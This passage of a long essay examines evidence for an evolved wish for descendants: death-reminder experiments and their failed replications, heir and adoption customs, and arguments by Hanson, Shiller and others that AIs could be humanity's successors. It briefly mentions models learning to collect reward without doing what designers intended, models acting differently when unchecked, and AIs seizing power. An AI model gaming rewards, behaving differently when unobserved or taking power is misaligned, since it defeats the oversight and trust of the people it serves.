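Men wanted between 0.74 and 0.94 more children after writing about death, although the difference in the second experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. Women wanted slightly fewer. Wisman and Goldenberg suspected that women also coped with death by thinking about their careers and expected children to interfere with them. In the third experiment, they measured how much the students cared about a career. Death reminders reduced the number of children ambitious women wanted but made no difference to less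 ambitious women. Ambition made no clear difference among the men.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly. All 80 participants were women, and after the writing task each read an invented newspaper article about a survey of working mothers. The article reported either that motherhood was bad for women's careers or that it was compatible with success. Among women who read that motherhood was compatible with success, those who had thought about death wanted more children than those who had thought about television.

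However, that difference depends on an odd result in the comparison group. Among women who had written about television, those who read the encouraging article wanted fewer children than those who read that children would harm their careers. Wisman and Goldenberg admit that they don't know why. Among women who read the encouraging article, thinking about death raised the number to 2.75, the same as for women who read the discouraging article and wrote about television. This is weak evidence that women respond as men do once their worries about work are out of the way.

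The third experiment better separates the desire for children from the desire for sex. Students reported less interest in sex after writing about death, and those who wanted more sex tended to want fewer children. So increased sexual desire probably isn't why the men wanted more children. Being in a relationship made no difference, but Wisman and Goldenberg didn't ask how good the relationships were. Contu, Ambrosio and colleagues reported in *Quality of Romantic Relationships and Mortality Salience Predict Parenthood vs. Career-Oriented Intentions* (2023) that the quality of a relationship matters too.

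In the second experiment, the students also read an essay that praised the Netherlands. Death reminders made women like the essay more but had no effect on men. Wisman and Goldenberg concluded that the men had already comforted themselves by thinking about children and no longer needed to defend their country. To test that, they would have needed a group of men who wrote about death and read the essay without first being asked about children.

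Even if we accept all these results, they don't show that the men hoped to live on through their children. Children might also comfort a man by giving his life a purpose or making him proud of himself. Wisman and Goldenberg think all these motives work together, and they didn't try to separate them. They also doubt that people have a special evolved mechanism for wanting offspring. In their view, a man who becomes anxious about death turns to whatever his culture values, which may be fatherhood.

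Two other teams soon reported similar effects. Immo Fritsche and colleagues found in 2007 that death reminders increased the desire for children in women as well as men. A year later, Paul Mathews and Rebecca Sear studied 872 students at the London School of Economics. Some students answered questions about death before questions about having children, while the others answered the questions about children first (Times Higher Education, *Mortal men want more children*, 2008).

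The main question was how many children the students would ideally have in their lifetime, according to a later poster by Mathews (2010). Men averaged 2.52 after the questions about death and 2.29 without them. Women's ideal number did not rise, and neither sex became clearly more positive about the benefits of children or less worried about the costs.

The increase of 0.23 children is only about a quarter to a third of what Wisman and Goldenberg found in men. In their third experiment, two short questions about death changed men's answers by about one standard deviation, which is a very large change for so brief a task. Small experiments that reach statistical significance often exaggerate an effect, because a small effect would not have been significant in a small sample. The London experiment probably gives a better estimate of the effect's size, if there is an effect.

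### A different reason to have children when death is near

Another explanation comes from life history theory, the study of how organisms divide their effort between growing, surviving and reproducing. Where people often die young, those who wait to have children may die childless, so selection could have favoured people who had children earlier when they saw others dying. Someone who responds this way might long for a baby without thinking about being remembered.

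Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits this idea. Pepper and Nettle (2013), in *Death and the time of your life*, note that people tend to have their first child younger where mortality is high, and that births can rise after a sudden increase in local deaths. But they add that we know little about which signs of danger people respond to. Writing a paragraph about one's own death in a laboratory may not affect people in the same way as attending the funerals of three neighbours.

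Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, tested whether signs of danger change when people want children. After encountering cues of mortality, people who had grown up poor wanted children sooner, while people who had grown up wealthier wanted them later. If that result is right, thoughts of death have no single, simple effect on the wish for children. But there is some reason to doubt it. The same researchers had reported a similar pattern for taking risks and waiting for rewards, and Pepper and colleagues failed to find that pattern in any of three experiments with British participants, according to FORRT's *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*.

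### Failed replications

The wider research on death reminders is in serious doubt. In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues reported that, after thinking about their own death, Americans became more favourable towards someone who praised the United States and less favourable towards someone who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version. The effect did not appear in either group.

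Defenders of terror management theory objected that the project had departed from its plan by including laboratories with too few participants. This was a fair criticism of the first analysis, but the version published in 2022 still reported no effect under any conditions. FORRT's database of replications lists it as a failed replication in the entry *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*.

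Other researchers have also failed to replicate mortality salience effects. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes one experiment with 101 Norwegians and another with 784 Americans. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled the results of their own failed experiments and found an average effect that was not clearly different from zero.

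Writing about death does at least make people think about death. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed this in 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants. The effect was stronger when measured without a delay. Terror management theorists, however, usually recommend a delay, and Wisman and Goldenberg included one for that reason.

These failures mostly concern patriotism and similar attitudes, so they don't directly refute the experiments on the desire for children. Reminders of death could make men want children without making them more patriotic. But the experiments on the desire for children use the same writing task and rely on much the same theory, and researchers ran most of them with small groups of students before it was common to register a plan in advance. No large replication of Wisman and Goldenberg's experiments has settled whether their findings hold.

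The closest thing to one is a doctoral thesis from London, *Are risk of mortality and morbidity determinants of abortion behaviour and attitudes* (Virgo, 2015). Virgo ran two randomised experiments on whether reminders of death or illness would make young people less accepting of abortion, as we might expect if the reminders strengthened a wish for children. The reminders did not make them less accepting. In one experiment, women who had thought about death were *more* likely to say they would have an abortion if they were pregnant now, but this didn't happen in the other. The reminders had no significant effect on men's reproductive motives, although the earlier studies had found the clearest effect in men.

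Attitudes to abortion are an imperfect measure, because a man can want three children eventually and still think his girlfriend should be free to end a pregnancy now. But Virgo's results make it harder to trust the earlier ones. The experiments on death are at best weak evidence that some men want more children when reminded of death. They are even weaker evidence for the perpetuation desire, since none of them tested whether men wanted a child in order to leave something of themselves behind, or whether they cared about having grandchildren. People's choice of heirs is better evidence on both points, because it shows what they were prepared to do about the time after their death.

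## Heirs, lineages and adoption in the ethnographic and historical record

A man who arranges for someone to inherit his name is planning for after his death, and neither sexual desire nor love of babies explains why he does this. But people needed some idea of where children come from before they could plan to have descendants.

### Knowing where babies come from

The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth thinks that no other animal has this idea. She found no research on the question, so in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from* she reasons from what apes fail to grasp about other invisible causes. Chimpanzees can learn to sort objects by weight if they lift them first, but they do no better than chance without lifting them. Apes also seem to plan only hours or days ahead, while a pregnancy lasts for months. An ape that somehow worked out the connection between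 sex and birth could not tell the others, because apes have no language.

This evidence is indirect, since an animal could reason poorly about weight and still understand parentage. Dunsworth adds that apes who understood reproduction would behave differently, and that parents, for example, might take an interest in their grown offspring's mating. Bonobo mothers do help their sons reach fertile females, but they could do that out of attachment to their sons, without knowing that mating leads to babies. If Dunsworth is right, an ape can want to hold a baby but can't want grandchildren, and our ancestors couldn't want them either until they understood roughly how babies are made.

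People's understanding of conception could be wrong. During the First World War, people on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, told the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski that a woman became pregnant when the spirit of a dead member of her clan entered her body. They said that sex opened the way for the spirit, but that the father contributed nothing to the child. Malinowski described men who came home after a year or more away, found a new baby and accepted it without suspicion.

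Edmund Leach argued in 1966 that the islanders' belief that spirits cause pregnancy was religious doctrine and no sign of ignorance, since Christians who believe in the virgin birth know how other babies are made. H. A. Powell, who worked on the islands in the early 1950s, had heard two accounts there. Men gave the spirit version in formal discussions, such as those about land, while adults told children a version that involved semen. Melford Spiro replied to Leach that Malinowski's informants may have meant what they said. Powell's report favours Leach, although the islanders could have learned about semen from outsiders in the thirty years after Malinowski's visit.

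Whichever is right, Trobrianders cared about their lineages. They traced descent through women, so a man's heirs were his sister's sons. He could therefore want his line to continue without believing that he had helped to make any child.

In much of lowland South America, people believe a child can have several fathers, because they think every man who sleeps with the mother during pregnancy helps form the child. Among the Barí of Venezuela and Colombia, the extra fathers are expected to bring the child fish and game. Stephen Beckerman and colleagues reported in 1998 that 80% of Barí children with an extra father reached the age of 15, compared with 64% of those without one. At most one of the men can be the genetic father, but the others may still care about genetic descent. Each man has some chance of being the father, and if he dies young, another man already has a duty to feed his children.

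### Families without a number

People can know how babies are made without planning how many to have. When interviewers in Bamako, Mali, asked people how many children they wanted, some answered that it was up to God. The demographer van de Walle (1992) argued in *Fertility transition, conscious choice, and numeracy* that birth rates cannot fall until people begin to think of family size as a number.

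Later surveys broadly fit this. Using 19 years of data from 32 countries, Frye and Bachan found in *The demography of words* that answers without a number decline most early in a country's fall in fertility. *The Flexibility of Fertility Preferences in a Context of Uncertainty* reports that only two of 1,505 young women in Balaka, Malawi, failed to give a number in 2009. *Unrealized fertility among women in low and middle-income countries* reports that 29% of women aged 44–48 in Chad and 25% in Afghanistan still gave answers without a number, compared with under 1% in India and Nepal.

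A woman who doesn't say how many children she wants may still have a number in mind. *The tongue is venomous* describes Fulani women in rural Mali who thought about numbers of children but avoided saying them aloud because they believed that doing so invited supernatural harm. They also performed rituals to influence births and deaths, so they were not fatalistic. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, women have used modern contraceptives to have more children, by spacing births so that they could continue bearing children for longer. *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography* (Colleran, 2024) describes this, but also reports that people often have no clear reproductive goals and settle on an ideal family size as they go along.

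The missing numbers are evidence against the idea that people everywhere have always planned for a particular family size. They are much weaker evidence about whether people wished for a continuing line, because someone with that wish might want as many children as possible, or only one son who survives.

### How to supply a missing heir

Many couples never had a son who survived, and some societies had rules for supplying one. Under Deuteronomy 25, if a man dies without a son while he and his brother are living together, the brother must marry the widow. Their first son succeeds to the dead man's name, so "that his name be not put out of Israel". Anthropologists call this kind of marriage the levirate. If the brother refuses, the widow pulls off his sandal in front of the elders and spits in his face.

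In Genesis, Onan has this duty towards his elder brother's widow, but he avoids making her pregnant because he knows the child would not count as his. Genetically, the child would have been as much his as any other he fathered, so a man who wanted only to spread his genes would have welcomed the chance. Onan cared about whose son the child would be in law, perhaps because a son for his brother would have taken the elder brother's share of the inheritance. Even if the story is legend, its audience must have understood why a man would refuse.

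E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan, in the 1930s. He described how, when a man died without a son, a brother or nephew would use cattle to marry a wife in the dead man's name. The kinsman lived with her and fathered her children, but in law they were the dead man's. The Nuer feared that a neglected ghost would bring misfortune on his relatives. A man who married for a ghost might die before he had enough cattle to marry a wife of his own, and then a younger relative had to marry one for him. An infertile woman with enough cattle could also marry a wife, choose a man to make the wife pregnant, and become the children's legal father.

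In Rome, men who needed an heir often adopted one, usually a grown or nearly grown man. Cicero, complaining in 57 BC about an adoption he considered a sham, said that adopted sons normally inherited a family's name, wealth and religious rites. The general Lucius Aemilius Paullus had four sons. He let two other noble families adopt the elder two and kept the younger two to carry on his own house. In 167 BC, both of the younger boys died within days of the parade that celebrated his victory over Macedon. The elder two were still alive, but according to the historian Livy, Paullus told the Roman people that nobody was left in his house except himself.

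Paullus's two elder sons were still alive, and one of them, Scipio Aemilianus, later destroyed Carthage. They carried Paullus's genes, but they now belonged to the Scipios and the Fabii, so they would use those families' names and perform their rites. Paullus therefore had no heir to his name or his household rites. He still left the two sons his property. Polybius, who knew Scipio well, says that Scipio gave his share to his brother, who was less rich.

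Livy wrote more than a century later and may have composed the speech himself, but he evidently expected Romans to accept that a man with two living sons could be the last of his house. Paullus was also mourning the two boys he had just lost, not only his family name. The adoptions had mostly benefited the living. Two families gained promising heirs, the sons gained fortunes and connections, and Paullus no longer had to divide his estate among four sons.

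The Confucian philosopher Mencius said that the worst way to fail one's parents was to have no descendants. In imperial China, a man without a son was supposed to adopt one, preferably a brother's son, so that someone from the same male line would make offerings to the ancestors.

Japanese families were less strict, and have often adopted a grown man who marries a daughter and takes her surname. Osamu Suzuki, who led the Suzuki car company for four decades, joined the family this way when he married the founder's granddaughter. An adopted son-in-law's children are the family's genetic descendants through their mother, so the custom doesn't mean that families were indifferent to blood. But some households adopted an unrelated married couple, and some merchants passed over their own sons for an abler outsider. These households and merchants seem to have cared more about the household or the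 business than about descent.

These customs are good evidence that people in very different societies wanted a line to continue. Because a legal son could replace a genetic one, they are poor evidence of a desire to pass on genes. But most adopters had first tried to have a son of their own, and many then adopted a relative. Scipio's adoptive father, for example, was his first cousin.

### Adopting relatives

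In 1976 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that kinship is cultural and that evolutionary accounts of it must be wrong. He pointed out that in societies where children often move between households, many do not grow up with their closest genetic relatives. Joan Silk answered in 1980 with evidence from the Pacific islands, where most adoptive and foster parents were close relatives of the child. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour raising a relative's child. The pattern has lasted in rural Vanuatu, where 42 of 48 children living with neither biological parent in 2019 were living with relatives.

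But people can favour relatives without caring about their family line. An aunt usually knows the child already and is among the first to hear when the parents need help. The Vanuatu families mostly said that a child had moved because the parents had gone away to work, separated, or both. Many of those aunts and grandparents took the child in because of the parents' difficulties, not because they were looking for an heir.

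Some adopters want a child because they have none. Damas (1983) found in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines* that adoption on Pingelap Atoll clearly responded to rates of childlessness. On Namoluk, by contrast, adoption was more common than in the Chuuk lagoon even though fertility was higher. The anthropologist Mac Marshall thought adoption there was simply part of how relatives treated one another.

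A family can also adopt a stranger in order to have genetic descendants. In Taiwan under Japanese rule, parents often adopted an unrelated girl and raised her to marry their son, so her children would be their genetic grandchildren. This spared them the risks of finding him a bride later.

Some people define parenthood without reference to birth. In Zumbagua, in the highlands of Ecuador, people become parents by feeding and caring for a child over a long time, according to *Making Kin* (1995). A couple there who want descendants can have them through a child they have fed for years.

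The Marind-Anim of New Guinea relied on outsiders on a much larger scale. Colleran describes a ritual, held when a woman married and again after each birth, in which she had sex with many of her husband's clansmen in one night. The Marind believed the ritual promoted fertility, but it probably spread infections that left many women sterile. They made up for the lost births by adopting children and kidnapping women and children on head-hunting raids, and up to a fifth of the population came from outside. They raised these children as full members, often without telling them where they had been born.

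Colleran concludes that the Marind were reproducing their lineages and groups, though not necessarily through genetic kin. We can't tell from this whether any particular couple longed for a baby, needed another worker, or hoped that their clan would survive. But the Marind evidently thought that a stranger's child could continue the clan.

### Parents who gave children up

Many parents have abandoned their babies, which may seem at odds with a strong wish for descendants. In eighteenth-century Paris, parents left thousands of babies at foundling homes every year and sent many more to wet nurses in the country. Of about 21,000 babies born in the city in 1780, some 20,000 were fed by a woman other than their mother. Some historians and anthropologists took such figures as evidence that mothers have no inborn tendency to love their children. The anthropologist Hrdy (2001) argues in *The Past,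 Present, and Future of the Human Family* that they misread these mothers' behavior.

Most of the mothers who used wet nurses had to work to keep a shop or trade going. Children were more likely to survive when their parents paid more for their care. For much of the period, only 10–20% of babies abandoned at birth survived, compared with about 60% of those whose parents paid a country nurse for a full year and 80% of those with a nurse living in the family home. Hrdy concludes that most parents who paid for a nurse were trying to save money or time and did not want the child to die.

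Like Turke, Hrdy thinks people evolved to respond to how much help they can expect with their children, and that a mother's commitment to a newborn depends on that expectation. She finds the same pattern in tamarins, small South American monkeys in which the mother's mates and older offspring carry the young. In one captive colony, mothers abandoned their babies 12% of the time when they had older offspring to help, and 57% of the time when they had no help.

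A woman who gives up one baby in a bad year may raise more children in the end, so abandonment doesn't show that she has no wish for descendants. A Paris charity hospital provides a better clue to what moved these mothers. In 1831, 24% of the women who gave birth there abandoned their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then made some of the poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the share fell to 10%.

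Feeding a baby for eight days gave these women time to become attached to it, without making them richer or giving them more help at home. Some may have kept their babies because the reformers had shamed them, and we don't know how many later gave their babies up. Even so, a desire to care for a child who is present explains this result more easily than a plan to have descendants, which the women could have made before the birth.

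A wish for an heir could even put a baby at a disadvantage. Some French parents had the heir nursed at home and sent their other children away to be nursed. In 1781 Madame Roland visited a neighbour who had given birth to a daughter the day before. The father had hoped for a son and was ashamed; he seems to have wanted an heir more than a child. The baby lay in a distant room, sucking her fingers and waiting for the nurse who would take her to a village.

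### Did custom create the wish for a line?

People may inherit a desire to live on through descendants, which each culture shapes with its own rules about heirs. Alternatively, families may have needed heirs to hold land together, support the old and perform rites, and children may have learned to want what custom required. High death rates could have favoured such customs. *Fertility Transition, Socioeconomic Determinants of* notes that most traditional societies would have shrunk and disappeared without high fertility, whether or not their members understood this.

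Álvarez-Aragón (2025), in *Ancestral Beliefs and Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa*, examined what people who strongly want a family line are trying to continue. Many Africans believe that dead relatives influence the living, may return as babies, and can punish their descendants with infertility. In interviews in rural Benin, 95% of those who believed in their ancestors also thought that the ancestors cared deeply about the lineage continuing. In the most accurate comparison, ancestral beliefs were associated with about one extra child. Believers may differ from other people in many ways, so Álvarez-Aragón also compared migrants in the Congo who had moved from the same area to the same place but came from ethnic groups with different beliefs, and the association remained.

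If people have children partly to continue a lineage, they should need fewer when their siblings' children can continue it for them. The siblings whose children belong to the line are a man's brothers where descent passes through men, and a woman's sisters where it passes through women. In societies that traced descent through women and had strong ancestral beliefs, women with more sisters had fewer children, while the number of brothers made no such difference. The surveys didn't ask men about their siblings, but where descent passed through men and ancestral beliefs were strong, men who lived with more men of reproductive age had fewer children.

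A woman is as closely related to her brother's children as to her sister's, so if she cared about genetic relatives, both should matter to her. She can be surer that her sister's children are really her kin, which might explain why only the number of sisters had an effect. But that would be equally true where descent passes through men, and the number of sisters had no such effect there. Men in a crowded household might also have fewer children because each has less land, though it isn't obvious why this would happen only where people believed in ancestors. Álvarez-Aragón's findings are therefore fairly good evidence that these people wanted to continue the line their society recognised, whichever relatives it included.

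Their motive may also have been partly self-interested. In many of these societies, a dead person can become an ancestor only if they had children, often including a son, and the dead depend on their descendants for offerings. Álvarez-Aragón compares this to having children for support in old age, but with the support continuing after death. A man who expects to go hungry in the afterlife unless his grandson brings him food has a practical reason to want grandsons, much like the Turkish parents who expected their sons to support them in old age.

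The link between ancestral beliefs and family size was also stronger in societies organised around lineages than in those organised around age groups. This suggests that social institutions do much to sustain the wish to continue a family line, though they could be strengthening a wish that people would have anyway.

Most of the societies with elaborate rules about heirs had land, herds or titles to pass on. For most of human history, people were foragers who owned little to pass on. In 2016, Hervey Peoples, Pavel Duda and Frank Marlowe compared the religions of 33 forager societies and used the historical relationships between the societies to infer what their common ancestors believed. They concluded that early humans probably did not believe in ancestral spirits who intervene in human affairs. Such reconstructions are uncertain, but if this one is right, fear of angry ancestors came too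 late to explain why a wish to continue the family line would have evolved.

These customs still depended on what people were able to care about. The Nuer would not have spent cattle on a wife for a dead man if they had been unable to care about the dead, or about what would happen after their own deaths. But that ability could be a by-product of foresight and affection, as the wish for a legacy could be. Similar customs arose in places as far apart as Rome and Japan, but that doesn't show that people inherited a wish to continue their line either, since families with property face similar problems everywhere. If people did inherit such a wish, it can't have been very specific about who belongs to the line, because a sister's son, a child fathered on behalf of a dead man and an adopted adult have all satisfied it.

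## The argument that evolved desires favour artificial successors

Families that needed an heir have accepted nephews, other men's sons and grown adults, and some futurists would also accept machines. The best-known version of this idea is in *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes him as foreseeing a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place. Moravec also thought that people could become machines themselves. He believed that a person is a pattern of activity in the head and body and "the rest is jelly", so anyone whose pattern continued in a computer would survive.

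Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He expected people to replace their worn-out organs and eventually every part of their brains, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children".

Moravec and Minsky were describing two different hopes. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece hopes to go on living, and if it works she has survived rather than reproduced. A machine that a company builds from scratch would be somebody new, and her wish to stay alive gives her no reason to care about it. Minsky also presented the comparison with children only as an attitude he preferred. The New Atlantis article said it was hard to see any evolutionary justification for people helping to bring about their own extinction, and Robin Hanson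 has since tried to supply one.

### Hanson's argument step by step

Hanson made the argument in Quillette and defended its terms in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that are wary of rivals living at the same time, even similar ones, and that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A descendant is anything that a creature brings about and that inherits its features, through DNA or in any other way.
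3. AIs inherit a great deal of human culture, and will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
4. Future AIs are therefore our descendants and not our rivals, so hostility towards them is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson means the second premise literally. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another pebble in the same direction, the second is technically your descendant, though a poor one, because friction soon ends the line. A computer virus that can change as it copies itself is a better one. A novel's descendants include later novels and the writers it influenced. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well. But an AI that took the place of our grandchildren would do great harm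 to our other descendants, so it would fail the third criterion.

Hanson compares building AIs to settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake to ban space travel for fear that settlers might one day outnumber the people on Earth and kill them, because no settlers exist yet and anyone alive today might have descendants among them. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. In the case of AIs, that exception covers nearly everybody, because none of their descendants by birth will be computer programs.

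People might draw three conclusions from this argument that are easy to confuse. The first is that selection would favour a preference for artificial successors, the second is that people already have this preference, and the third is that they ought to have it. Each could be true without the others. For example, selection favoured a taste for sugar and most people have it, but it does not follow that they ought to eat more sweets.

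### Genes and memes have different descendants

Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, argues in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that a person has no single lineage. Our DNA goes to our children, our ideas may go to pupils and strangers, and even our gut bacteria leave descendants. An AI may inherit our ideas, but it will not inherit our DNA unless someone makes a considerable effort to preserve it. When people protest that machines could end the human line, Tyler thinks they are defending one lineage against competition from another, not making a mistake.

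The village indigobird, an African species, shows why it matters which lineage we count. It lays its eggs in the nests of the red-billed firefinch, and young male indigobirds learn firefinch songs. By Hanson's definition, such a male is partly a descendant of the firefinch that raised him, because he carries on its song. But feeding him does not help spread the firefinch's genes. Selection on those genes would favour a firefinch that gave more of the food to its own chicks.

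Under Hamilton's rule, selection on genes would never favour giving up a child for the sake of a machine, however much the machine benefited, because a person and a machine have a relatedness of zero. Selection could favour building machines as tools to help one's relatives, but not as heirs.

Hanson replies that DNA is only one way to pass on behaviour, and that culture has driven human evolution for at least the last ten thousand years. Selection among ideas could favour an idea that led people to build machines that spread it. Missionary religions already spread through people who convert strangers, and some of these missionaries have no children. But an idea can spread this way even when it harms the people who hold it. Tyler blames falling birth rates on such ideas, which people now pick up mostly from outside their families and which take up time and money that could have gone to raising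 children. This is one of several explanations for small families, and not the best supported. But if it is right, a programmer who builds an AI instead of having a child is an extreme example of the same process.

Hanson's own earlier essay on the values of future beings, published on Overcoming Bias, adds a further difficulty. He argued that when bodies and culture evolve together, the whole package must tend to favour the reproduction of all its parts. A successor mind would copy the culture but leave out the body. Hanson has since called DNA "a temporary choice" that was never going to last for ever. He may be right, and a world of machines would probably then fill up with machines that are good at making more machines. But this selection among machines would give no advantage to humans who had stepped aside for them, because no humans would be left.

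### What people are attached to

Hanson largely agrees with his critics that people do not already prefer artificial successors. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* he points out that few of our ancestors had much chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, and that until recently nobody could help descendants without DNA. He concludes that selection never gave us a general habit of favouring distant descendants. It did make us wary of strange creatures, and he thinks this wariness misfires when people fear AI. He believes we would have inherited much warmer feelings towards artificial descendants if our ancestors had often met situations like this one.

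So the "evolutionary mistake" is only that people lack a feeling they might have inherited in a different past. Using contraception is a mistake in the same sense, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to stop. Hanson's explanation of the fear may still be right, because people distrust strangers more readily than their own kind. But one reader answered that we also inherited fears of predators, parasites and hostile tribes, which would be appropriate if AIs behaved like any of them.

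Another reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that people seldom care about descendants as such. They love particular people they know, and they care about humanity because of what they share with other humans. This fits most of what parents do, but it may understate how much people care about those they will never meet. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, while all those now alive live out their natural lives. Nobody loses a loved one early, yet Scheffler expects that most of us would find the prospect deeply depressing. If he is right, people want humanity to continue. They don't necessarily want their own descendants to be part of it, since someone without children could feel just as bad.

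Some people do say they would welcome replacement by AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation that requires no inherited liking for machines. In his account, people who follow AI closely find its risks painful to think about, and stories in which replacement is noble or inevitable spread because they relieve that discomfort. A reader objected that one could explain away the belief that AI is dangerous just as easily, by saying that people enjoy having a secret and important insight. That is a fair objection to using Kulveit's account as evidence that people who welcome replacement are wrong. It doesn't make their views any better as evidence of an evolved desire, because people can also reach such views by argument.

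### Whether AIs inherit values or descriptions of values

The third premise of Hanson's argument is that AIs inherit our culture, including our laughter, love, friendship, law and democracy. But critics suspect that a language model, the kind of AI that learns from huge amounts of text, only contains descriptions of love, as a library does, and doesn't learn to love as a child does.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason for the suspicion. Living things have to keep themselves going, and Heylighen thinks all values began with that need. An animal that eats poisonous berries dies, so selection gave animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter ones. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, and in Heylighen's view it has no drives of its own and takes its goals from the user's requests. But Heylighen also thinks that models absorb human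 values from human writing, as patterns they can apply when they answer.

This is less damaging to Hanson than it may seem, because his definition of a descendant requires only that our features carry on. A model that reliably treats people kindly has inherited kindness in his sense, whether or not it feels anything. A bigger problem is that he values descendants for their ability to keep a line going, and a model with no drive to reproduce depends on people to make the next one. Novels depend on people in much the same way, and Hanson ranks them low for this reason.

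Heylighen may underestimate what training can do. Developers also train models by rewarding some behaviour, and Heylighen describes how these systems can learn to collect the reward without doing what their designers intended. That tendency comes neither from the model's user nor from anything humanity wished to hand down. So even if future AIs do acquire goals of their own, those goals may come less from us than anything else about them does. Someone who wants human values to continue would want to know which values a particular AI has, and whether it acts on them when nobody is checking.

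### Fear of an enemy tribe

Hanson also argues that people fear AIs for much the same reason that some people fear foreigners. After recording long conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, he proposed in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of their disagreements is how strongly each person sides with humans against machines. People who side more strongly with humans also tend to think worse of AIs' motives, see AIs as all alike and expect them to change faster. He thinks these opinions would not be so closely correlated unless partiality caused them. He adds that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him more tolerant of strange ways of thinking.

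In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines the charge that people who fear AIs more than future humans are prejudiced. He reconstructs the reasoning behind it as a claim that AIs are no more likely than future humans to murder people, seize power or create a worthless future. He replies that many of the people most worried about AI already care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that they run on silicon. He adds that some differences are good reasons for fear, and that you are right, for example, to keep your babies away from someone who likes to murder people.

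The argument then depends on what AIs will be like. Hanson expects them to share many of our values because companies will build them to do human jobs, and he expects law and competition to keep them peaceful, as they do with people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values similar to ours. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would hold once AIs had most of the power to enforce or break them. One of Carlsmith's readers defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause, and that AIs may not have one either. Another replied that this gives little comfort unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side.

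Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's point that our human descendants will also have values we would dislike, since values have always drifted. Carlsmith says that if their values would horrify us even after careful reflection, we have a reason to try harder to influence the future, not to relax about machines. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but Carlsmith thinks he might have come to agree with us if someone had explained why it was wrong. In that case, Aristotle would have had no reason to regret how we turned out. Hanson can't easily rely on this reassurance, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

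Even if Hanson is right that the fear is a prejudice, overcoming it would not give anyone a reason to prefer machines to children. Most people don't fear their neighbours' children but still leave their money to their own children.

### Shiller's case for replacement

Hanson's argument needs a further step to show what people ought to want, and he takes it, with some hesitation, in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. Our values came from a mixture of selection and accident, and he looks for a principled way to decide which parts to keep when thinking about the distant future. Keeping every accident seems absurd to him, so he is tempted by the opposite extreme: seeing himself as trying to win the game of natural selection and treating everything else as error.

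A reader answered with a choice between two futures. In one, your descendants have become mindless rodents that aliens carry all over the galaxy and never allow to die out. In the other, they are intelligent people, but few in number and confined to Earth. The first future is far more successful in evolutionary terms, but hardly anyone would choose it. Hanson could count this reaction among the accidents he would discard, but he would then be discarding most of what makes people care about the future.

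Judging successors by their success at natural selection doesn't particularly favour machines, either. In a later interview on The Trajectory, a podcast about possible successors to humanity, Hanson warned that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive one will probably replace it. By that standard, a religious community with seven children per family could be as good a successor as any AI.

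The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reaches a more radical conclusion without appealing to evolution. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can leave out our worst traits. These minds would not age or be cruel to each other. They might also need fewer resources than we do, so the same land and energy could support better lives if we used them for artificial minds.

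Most people agree that it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even when our choice changes who will be born, as climate policy would over a century. Shiller argues that there is no clear line between this duty and a duty to make future generations much better off through a small sacrifice of our own. He concludes that if we accept both duties, and artificial minds would have much better lives than humans, we should let them replace us. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not forbid anyone to have children. Humanity would end gradually, as each generation chose to have too few children to replace itself.

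Shiller responds to several objections. If a good life needs some struggle and failure, he says, designers could include them, and in better amounts than evolution happened to give us. He thinks starting afresh will be easier than improving humans, because nobody designed our bodies for repair. And if human beings add to the world's variety, a few small communities would be enough. But he calls it very reasonable to deny that we can make conscious machines, or that we could know we had made them.

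Shiller and Hanson both favour artificial successors, but they disagree about evolved feelings. Hanson appeals to what selection would have made us feel. Shiller treats our attachment to our own species as a bias, related to racism and sexism, that we should set aside. But he can't ignore evolved desires, because his principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and how much we would lose depends on what we want. If everyone paired off and each couple had one child, the population would halve with each generation. A population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall to one person. Until near the end, almost everyone could have a child to love. People who wanted only that would lose little, but people who wanted their line to continue would lose what they cared about.

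### A successor mind and the six desires

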